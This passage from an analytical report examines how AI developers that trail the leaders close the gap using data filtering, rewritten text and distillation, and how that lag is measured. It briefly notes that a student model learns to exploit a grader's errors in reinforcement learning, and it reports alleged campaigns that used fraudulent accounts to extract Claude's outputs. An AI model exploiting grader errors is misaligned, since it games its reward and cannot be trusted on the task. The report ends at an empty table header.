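A follower may not get the full factor of 6.6. Meta heavily overtrained Llama 3 8B, and late in such a run another trillion tokens improves the model very little. By the loss formula in the previous section, going from the smaller run to the larger one on the same data lowers the loss only as much as 2.6 times more compute does for compute-optimal models. If one token of better data is equivalent to 6.6 ordinary tokens, a follower training compute-optimal models gets the full factor. If better data instead lowers the loss by a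 fixed amount, the follower gets a factor of about 2.6.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that removing duplicates can discard better text than it keeps. The FineWeb team removed near-duplicates across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, working from the newest to the oldest, and the resulting models barely improved. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so text found only in an old snapshot tends to be junk. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately gave better models and left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

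The same team had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, and used it to keep 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 33.6% on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of this text. With Matrix, the next-best public dataset on that test, it needed about 300 billion tokens to match that score, so the multiplier is nearly 8. However, guessing gets 25% on MMLU, so both models had learned only a little of what it tests. The filter had also selected the kind of schoolbook text that MMLU covers, and models trained on the unfiltered FineWeb were better at predicting most ordinary web text.

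Gains are smaller when the comparison dataset is already good. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer filtering method with Li and colleagues' method, using models with 3 billion parameters. The newer method matched the average score of Li and colleagues' method with 39 billion tokens instead of 60 billion, a multiplier of about 1.5.

### Why the best filter depends on compute

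Developers can also prune data, which means dropping examples that are sound but would teach the model little. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) showed in theory and with image classifiers that pruning can make error fall faster than the usual power law as the dataset grows, provided the developer can rank examples well by difficulty. Keeping the hard examples worked better when the initial dataset was large, while keeping the easy ones worked better when it was small.

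Language-model developers face a similar choice. A developer with little compute can train on only part of the web and might as well use the best part, while one with a lot of compute will run out of the best part and have to repeat it or lower its standards. A.X K2's developers had a pool of 16.2 trillion tokens, far more than they had the compute to train on, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). They therefore raised their quality thresholds and moved towards harder documents as training went on. Filtering can also be too strict. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), common rules of thumb for spotting bad web pages would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in science, code and mathematics pages, about 1.8 trillion in all. Beam's developers therefore sorted pages by subject first and filtered each subject differently.

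Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of using no filter. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the data as often as necessary. The unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low, but with enough compute, models of 330 million parameters or more did better on it than on any filtered version. Sufficiently large models could even learn from pages whose words the team had shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared on the same page.

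From these and somewhat larger runs, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version at around 1e30 FLOP, over 1,000 times GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute. This figure is very uncertain because their largest pool held only 10 billion tokens. But the trend favours followers, because a good filter helps developers with the least compute most.

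### Rewritten and synthetic text

A language model can rewrite a rambling web page as a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the company DatologyAI trained 8-billion-parameter models on text rewritten in several such styles. These models needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly processed web dataset, a multiplier of 7.7. They needed 66 billion to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of Nemotron-Synth, which Nvidia had also made by rewriting good web pages, a multiplier of 2.7. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it had a commercial interest in these results. It also started from well-filtered pages, and part of the larger multiplier may come from that filtering.

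DatologyAI found that a small model could do the rewriting, since going from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters improved the results only slightly. Rewriting therefore takes much less compute than training. A 3-billion-parameter model uses about 6 billion operations to write a token, whereas training an 8-billion-parameter model on that token takes about 48 billion. For a follower training a model a hundred times larger, the rewriting would take almost no compute by comparison. Because a small model is enough, rewriting also doesn't depend on access to a rival's best model, unlike the methods in the next section.

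Rephrased text works best when mixed with natural text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, trained more than 1,000 models on different combinations of natural and synthetic text. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on ordinary web text. With a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text, models reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone, at the larger data budgets. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch did less well, and mixtures containing it showed some signs of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on other models' output.

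A given source also seems to yield only a limited amount of useful synthetic text. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) generated mathematical training text from existing documents and found that improvement levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. That is a lot for one subject, but only about 2% of the 14 trillion tokens that a follower with a tenth of Astra's estimated compute would need for compute-optimal training.

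### Olmo 3 and the factor of six

Most companies keep secret how they prepare their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published everything for its Olmo 3 models, including the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cut 38.7 billion web pages to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, then sorted the rest into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. Since duplicates are a weak sign that a page is good, the team then repeated the better pages on purpose. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times.

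To choose the mixture, the team trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different proportions of the topics and sources. It then fitted formulas that predicted test performance from the proportions and searched for the mixture with the best predicted result. That mixture contained far more science and software than the web does. In a trial with 1-billion-parameter models, it improved performance on 41 of 54 tasks.

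After the main pre-training run on 5.5 trillion tokens, the largest model had a short second stage, called midtraining, on the best data. This stage made up less than 4% of the tokens so far but raised the model's average on a set of mathematics tests from 48 to 70, and on code from 30 to 40. Some of the data closely resembled the tests. For each of the 7,500 practice problems that come with the MATH benchmark, the team generated 100 similar ones, and in a trial this dataset raised the MATH score by 13 points. Training on data this similar to a benchmark improves the benchmark score more than it improves mathematical ability in general.

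The finished model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is often described as having matched its rivals with a sixth of the tokens. Ettinger and colleagues say only that it narrowed the gap. The comparison is with Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Olmo scored higher on 7 of the 16 tests in the paper's main table:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
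| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo did well in areas where a developer can write many problems with checkable answers. It did worse on knowledge, which a model learns mostly from the text it is trained on, and training on a sixth of the tokens seems to have hurt it there.

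The factor of six also includes distillation. The team used worked examples from two stronger reasoning models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1, to teach Olmo to reason, and used other models to rewrite much of the midtraining text. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats six as an upper bound on the efficiency gain. Alibaba probably used distillation too, since Ettinger and colleagues believe the Qwen 3 models learned from Alibaba's largest one. Qwen 3 32B, like Llama 3 8B, was also trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, so the same doubt about converting tokens into compute applies.

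Olmo 3 still shows what a small budget can buy. Its pre-training took about 1.1e24 FLOP, roughly 2% of GPT-5's estimated total. The whole project took 56 days, not counting a later extension of the reinforcement learning, and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes earlier work on the recipe, which the team developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. For mathematics alone, the team tried 25 data sources in 80 short training runs.

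### Tasks as training data

Reinforcement learning tasks are also training data, but their value is hard to express as a compute multiplier because better tasks can raise the performance ceiling as well as speed up learning.

Olmo 3's last training stage shows how the choice of tasks determines what more compute improves. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning on the same tasks for another 21 days with 224 GPUs. IFBench rose from 47.6 to 68.1 and AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1. MMLU rose by one point, GPQA fell slightly, and a test of general chat fell by five points. Most of the improvement was in following precise instructions and in mathematics, which many of the tasks covered. The team stopped because it ran out of compute, before performance had fully levelled off, so at that point it needed compute more urgently than new tasks. A developer with more compute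 would reach the limit of the same tasks sooner, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a fixed set of problems.

Good tasks for agents are more expensive to make than mathematics problems. An agent that learns to use a computer or maintain a large program needs a working environment to practise in and a grader it can't fool. Epoch AI expects that laboratories short of compute will have to build such environments and do the training themselves, even if they also learn from a stronger model's outputs.

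### How much text is left, and how often it can be repeated

Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text and projected that developers would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Mohri and colleagues cite their work for a stock of 200 to 500 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, in a study of the limits to scaling, put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words. After accounting for images, video, repetition and differences in quality, it estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Even the low end would be enough for a training run of 6e28 FLOP, over 80 times Astra's estimated compute.

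Good text is much scarcer. Li and colleagues started with 240 trillion tokens, and 3.8 trillion remained after they filtered the text and removed duplicates. A developer that wants more text of that quality has to find it elsewhere, rewrite what it has, or train on the same text more than once.

Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth. Their formula converts repeated data into the amount of fresh data that would have the same effect:

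D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of times the developer repeats them after the first pass, and D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be worth the same. R* is a constant, estimated at about 15.4, that sets how fast repeated tokens lose value. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, so the developer loses very little. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 and forty are worth 15.2, and the value never exceeds 16.4 however many passes the developer makes.

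By this formula, four passes over Li and colleagues' 3.8 trillion tokens are worth 14.2 trillion fresh ones, about what the compute-optimal follower with a tenth of Astra's estimated compute would need. The leader would need 42 trillion. It could reach that with about 17 passes, but repetition would waste more than a third of its training. A shortage of good text therefore affects the leader first, and a follower could reach its smaller scale with public data alone.

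The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it implies that another pass over the data never does harm. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. After enough passes, the models began to memorize the training text and got worse at predicting other text. Very large models had the same problem. Without other changes, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

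The first change that helped was increasing weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero and discourages memorization. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. The second was training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Kim and colleagues estimate that together these changes could, in the limit, match the standard method's loss with 5.2 times less data. A developer doesn't have to run all the models afterwards, since a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

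These methods use more compute to save data, but a compute-poor follower needs the reverse. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold a year, so leaders will have more and more use for these methods. If the methods work at scale, they will weaken the follower's advantage from needing less text. A follower might still use them in a narrow subject where good text is rare. In one test on mathematics, averaging several models trained on 4 billion tokens beat the usual method on 73 billion.

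### A threefold advantage against a tenfold gap

The multipliers from these experiments fall into two groups, depending on the comparison.

| Source | Better data | Compared with | Model size | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Filtered web text, code and mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 7 billion | 2.6 to 6.6 |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Educational web text | Matrix | 1.7 billion | about 8, on one test |
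| *BeyondWeb* | Rewritten web text | RedPajama | 8 billion | 7.7 |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | One-third rephrased text | Web text alone | various | 5 to 10 |
| *BeyondWeb* | Rewritten web text | Nemotron-Synth | 8 billion | 2.7 |
| Gowtham and colleagues | Newer filtering method | Li and colleagues' method | 3 billion | 1.5 |

Good data can be worth five to ten times the compute when the alternative is ordinary web text, but perhaps only 1.5 to 3 times when the alternative is data that someone has already refined well. A follower should expect the lower range, because the leaders refine their data too. According to DatologyAI, for example, OpenAI has singled out synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5's development. A follower also can't multiply the figures in the table together, because several of the methods fix the same faults in the same web pages.

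If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but data methods worth three times the leader's, its effective compute is 3 to the leader's 10, which leaves a gap of about 3.3 times. By the loss formula, the follower's reducible loss would be 1.24 times the leader's, compared with 1.51 times if their data were equally good. If both compute budgets grew fivefold a year, the better data would cut the lag from about 17 months to 9. To close the gap entirely, the follower's data would have to be ten times as good as the leader's.

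The threefold advantage might be larger or smaller at frontier scale. DatologyAI's largest comparison took under 1e22 FLOP per run, and Astra's estimated compute is about 80,000 times that. Li and colleagues found that dataset rankings at small scale predicted the rankings at 7 billion parameters well, with a correlation of 0.96 between models of 1.4 billion and 7 billion, so a follower can test datasets for about a fifteenth of the cost. But the size of the advantage could still change with scale. Mohri and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, whereas Meta's large speed-ups from rephrased text appeared at the larger data budgets. The gap would be 6.7 if the true multiplier at frontier scale were 1.5, and 2 if it were 5.

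The advantage also lasts only until the leader adopts the same methods. Li and colleagues, the FineWeb team and the Allen Institute all published their data and methods, so a leader can use them as easily as a follower can. A follower that keeps its methods secret may keep its advantage longer, but researchers who change companies take what they know with them.

Leaders also have private data. A company with hundreds of millions of users can train on their conversations where its terms allow, and it can pay publishers for text and specialist firms for training tasks. Outsiders can't run controlled experiments on this data, so its value is unknown. If it gave the leader even a 1.5x multiplier, the follower in this example would face a 5x gap instead of 3.3x.

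## Experiments on training with a stronger model's outputs

A leader can keep its training data secret, but anyone who uses its models receives text that the data helped to produce. A follower can train its own model (the student) on text from the leader's model (the teacher), which is called distillation. Distillation favours followers more than better filtering does, because the leader's best model has no stronger teacher.

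### Two meanings of distillation

Ordinary pre-training teaches a model only which token came next. In strict distillation, the method of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra a probability of 90%, Sydney 8% and unrelated words almost nothing. From this one example, the student learns that Canberra is the answer and that Sydney is a plausible wrong answer.

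The student minimizes

−Σ p(a) ln q(a)

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p(a) is the teacher's probability and q(a) is the student's. If p is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others, this is the ordinary loss, −ln q.

Most people now use "distillation" more loosely, to mean training a student model on text written by a teacher model, just as it would train on any other text. The teacher samples each token at random from its probabilities, so over many examples the student learns much the same thing as it would from the probabilities themselves, but with more noise.

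The loose method needs only ordinary customer access. As Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues explain in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), a company that sells access to a model usually hides the model's architecture, training data and next-token probabilities, so customers see only the text. Strict distillation needs the probabilities, so in practice the teacher must be an open-weight model or one of the developer's own.

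Text bought from a stronger model is cheap enough for post-training but not for pre-training. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens cost $200,000. A follower with a tenth of Astra's estimated compute would need 14 trillion tokens for pre-training, which would cost $700 million.

### A scaling law for strict distillation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the student's loss, L_S, with

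L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The bracket works as in the formula for ordinary training, so a bigger student that sees more tokens gets closer to its teacher. The teacher's own size and training matter only through L_T. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

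g = L_T^(−c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L₀ is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are fitted constants. When the teacher is weak compared with the student, g is small and the student can copy the teacher almost perfectly. As the teacher improves, g grows, and eventually its growth outweighs the fall in L_T. Past that point, a better teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. A follower that wants a small model may therefore do better with a mid-sized teacher than with the leader's best model.

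Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training always catches up with distillation if the student has enough compute and data. Larger students reach this point at a higher budget. Below that budget, distillation is more efficient, but only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Followers meet this condition because someone else has already paid to train the teacher. A developer that has to train a teacher for just one student would do better to train the student directly.

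The law fits the experiments to within about 1% of the loss, but that margin is nearly as large as the 1.2% change in total loss that a tenfold compute gap produced in the earlier example. The law describes strict distillation during pre-training, which a follower can't do with GPT-6. Leaders can do it with their own models, and Busbridge and colleagues cite Google's Gemini and Gemma families as examples.

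### Imitation in 2023

Early attempts at the loose method gave disappointing results. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT's answers to ordinary users. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models' scores on academic knowledge, factual questions and programming stayed flat or fell. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

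Imitation did work on a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, a student model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. For general ability, starting from a larger pre-trained model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that followers should build better pre-trained models instead of relying on imitation.

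Followers now have much better pre-trained models to start from, many of them free to download. The teachers' outputs have also changed. ChatGPT in 2023 mostly gave finished answers, whereas a reasoning model can write out its working over thousands of tokens, including its mistakes and corrections. A student trained on this text can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer looks like.

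### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025. It also used R1 to generate 800,000 training samples and trained several existing open-weight models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Epoch AI describes this as strict distillation, but DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes ordinary training on the generated text. The results are therefore direct evidence of what a follower could do with text alone, provided the text includes the teacher's reasoning.

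| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student reached 91% of R1's score on the AIME competition problems and 87% on GPQA's science questions. Scores fell slowly as student size decreased to 14 billion parameters, then quickly below that. Most of this decline doesn't show up on MATH because its problems are easier.

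The smallest student got three times GPT-4o's score on AIME but was 16 points behind it on GPQA, where random guessing gets 25%. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama student beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on GPQA (65.2 to 62.1) but scored slightly lower on AIME (70.0 to 72.6). This is probably because worked solutions teach a method of solving problems, while scientific knowledge depends more on the student's size and pre-training.

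This training took very little compute. Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens, so training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 8e20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. But that excludes the student's pre-training, which Alibaba had already done.

To test whether the student could have learned the same things by trial and error, DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation. That model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, well below the distilled version on both.

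### How much compute distillation saves

Anson Ho of Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much compute is saved by training on a stronger model's outputs. Models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less to reach the same score on MATH. Ho distrusts both figures as measures of general ability because they differ so much.

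Ho has weaker evidence on broad ability. Besides Olmo 3, he points to OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the gap is wider on some benchmarks. Ho concludes that distillation can probably cut compute several-fold while keeping about 95% of the teacher's performance across many areas, but he doubts that it can cut compute tenfold. In a narrow area, he thinks the savings are probably far larger.

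If the true factor is four, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would face an effective compute gap of 2.5 times. If both budgets grew fivefold a year, as in the earlier examples, the follower's lag would shrink from about 17 months to 7.

This factor can't simply be multiplied by the threefold advantage from better data, because the two overlap. Much of the best training data is now text that a stronger model wrote, and Olmo 3's factor of six already includes both. Multiplying them would give a factor of twelve, enough to close the gap, but would count the overlap twice. The leader also distils its own large models into smaller ones, so a follower gains less against the leader's cheaper products than against its best model.

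### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student that only imitates its teacher can hardly surpass it. Under Busbridge and colleagues' formula, even a student of unlimited size trained on unlimited text only matches the teacher's loss. Some students in their experiments reached a lower loss than their teachers, which the formula doesn't allow for. But these were small models trained on web text, so the result is weak evidence that a follower could surpass GPT-6 by training on its outputs.

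Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it rewards the model for solving the problem, not for resembling the teacher. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers and the right format, without first showing the model any worked examples. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

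DeepSeek then combined the two methods. It trained the original pre-trained model on a few thousand worked examples, which people and a language model had rewritten from R1-Zero's reasoning. The new model scored 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%. After a further round of each, the finished R1 reached 79.8%, just above R1-Zero. Its competitive programming rating was 2,029, against R1-Zero's 1,444, but it scored four points lower on GPQA. So a model that began by imitating another passed it in some areas. But both were built on the same pre-trained model, and a follower usually starts from a weaker one than the leader's. DeepSeek thinks surpassing human intelligence may still take stronger pre-trained models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need compute.

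A stronger model can also grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, so a student trained this way could in principle surpass its grader, which it could never do by copying the grader's outputs. But if the grader makes errors, the student learns to exploit them.

A leader can limit this kind of copying by keeping its best model to itself or to selected customers. Say it releases a model three months after finishing it, and a follower needs another four months to collect text, train and release. The follower's model then appears seven months after the leader finished its own, however well the copying works. If the leader waits a year, the delay is sixteen months. This holds back a follower that wants to keep pace with the leader, but it doesn't protect models already on sale, such as GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra.

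Distilled models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. Ho suspects that developers often tune them to particular benchmarks, and he notes that OpenAI's mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual recall. But those models are small as well as distilled, and small models recall fewer facts however they are trained. To separate the effects of size and distillation, researchers would have to take distilled and ordinary models of the same size that score equally on familiar benchmarks, then compare them on tests that neither developer had seen. The results so far support the narrower conclusion that a distilled model can come close to its teacher in mathematics while remaining well behind it in factual knowledge.

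### The accusations

Since DeepSeek released R1, American officials and companies have suspected it of using OpenAI's models. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported similar attempts to collect Gemini's outputs.

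Anthropic gave the most detail. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had broken its terms of service. It said it was highly confident in the attributions, which rest largely on its own records.

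The number of exchanges means little without their length. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which the researcher Nathan Lambert suggested. The third column shows Anthropic's counts multiplied by that figure.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer |
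| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

On this estimate, the text that DeepSeek allegedly took from Claude was less than half the size of the dataset used to teach R1's reasoning to smaller models. MiniMax's total is over 30 times the size of the R1 dataset, and Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

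In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. It alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and described distillation as the core of the companies' development.

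The agencies' own figures make that claim hard to accept for pre-training, which takes trillions of tokens. It is plausible for post-training, since a few billion tokens were enough to greatly improve the models trained on R1's outputs. The advisory also mistakenly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The advisory doesn't measure how much the companies gained, which Just Security concedes is difficult to do from outside.

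China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, as Osmonbekov reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had already acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its pre-trained model may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding OpenAI's text in the last phase of pre-training, but that denial doesn't cover post-training, where such text would be most useful.

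Osmonbekov also cites an analyst, Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese laboratories with a much more efficient version of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others. Both this and the accusations could be true. Some evidence for the practice comes from outside the American companies' records. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which found Chinese organizations using American models' output for training in increasingly sophisticated ways.

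Whether this is theft is a separate dispute. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, but objects to competitors using it without permission. Critics answer that American companies trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, often without asking its owners.

### Restrictions since

Anthropic responded to the campaigns with better detection, stricter checks on some types of accounts, and work on making its outputs less useful for training. The US agencies recommended that companies share information about suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic added safeguards in October 2026 that make its models' reasoning harder to extract. Zhou also found that the US government had not by then put any company on the Entity List, its export blacklist,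 over distillation.

By late November the measures seemed to be having some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 and other models to tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic and to new American rules on the use of overseas data centres. Since both took hold at about the same time, the delays don't show how much these companies had relied on distillation. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

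## Measurements of how far followers trail

Followers use more compute, better data and distillation together, so the lag between their models and the frontier reflects the combined effect of all three. Published estimates of that lag in 2026 range from under two months to about ten months, sometimes for the same model. The estimates differ mostly because people choose different tests and convert scores into months in different ways.

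### From scores to months

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses the simplest method. If a follower releases a model on date D, and T is the earliest date on which a proprietary model had an equal or higher score, the lag is D − T. In June 2026, for example, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

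A follower's measured lag depends on which earlier model it is compared with, because two models rarely have exactly the same score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. The lag is therefore 8.4 months counting from GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 beat, or 5.0 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which still scores higher.

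A third option is to fit a smooth line through each side's best scores and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) prefers this method because it depends less on exactly when models are released, but notes that it hides sudden changes in pace.

The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so measuring it on release day makes followers look closer than averaging it over the whole period does.

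The same scores show how long other developers took to match GPT-5, a fixed target. Google had passed it by November 2025, 3.4 months after its release. Among open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 on 7 April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 two weeks later.

### How the ECI puts many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index built from nearly 40 benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Unlike a plain average of benchmark scores, it accounts for some tests being harder than others and doesn't require every model to have taken every test.

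Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Software estimates the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. It uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute.

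A test's slope determines how large a score difference a given ECI gap produces. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, which sets abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If a leader scores 50% on both, a follower 8 ECI points behind would score 35% on WeirdML and 16% on ARC-AGI under the formula.

The scale's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By this measure, a model that scores above 150 has matched GPT-5.

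In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model. The old version found one best fit and estimated its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the benchmark scores and refitting. The new version calculates a probability distribution for each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. An AI model's published ECI is the mean of its capability distribution, with a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

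The Bayesian version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information. It was designed partly to allow direct comparisons between two models, which lag calculations require. All the ECI lags below predate the revision.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through tasks with tools), and older question-answering tests.

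### The main results

Two government bodies publish their own measurements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro across five subject areas (CAISI, 2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses on hacking ability. The two bodies also tested Kimi K3 together (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

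*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measures Z.AI's GLM-5.3 on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's separate index for hacking. The newest figure comes from the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compared models up to 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Date | Follower | Method | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
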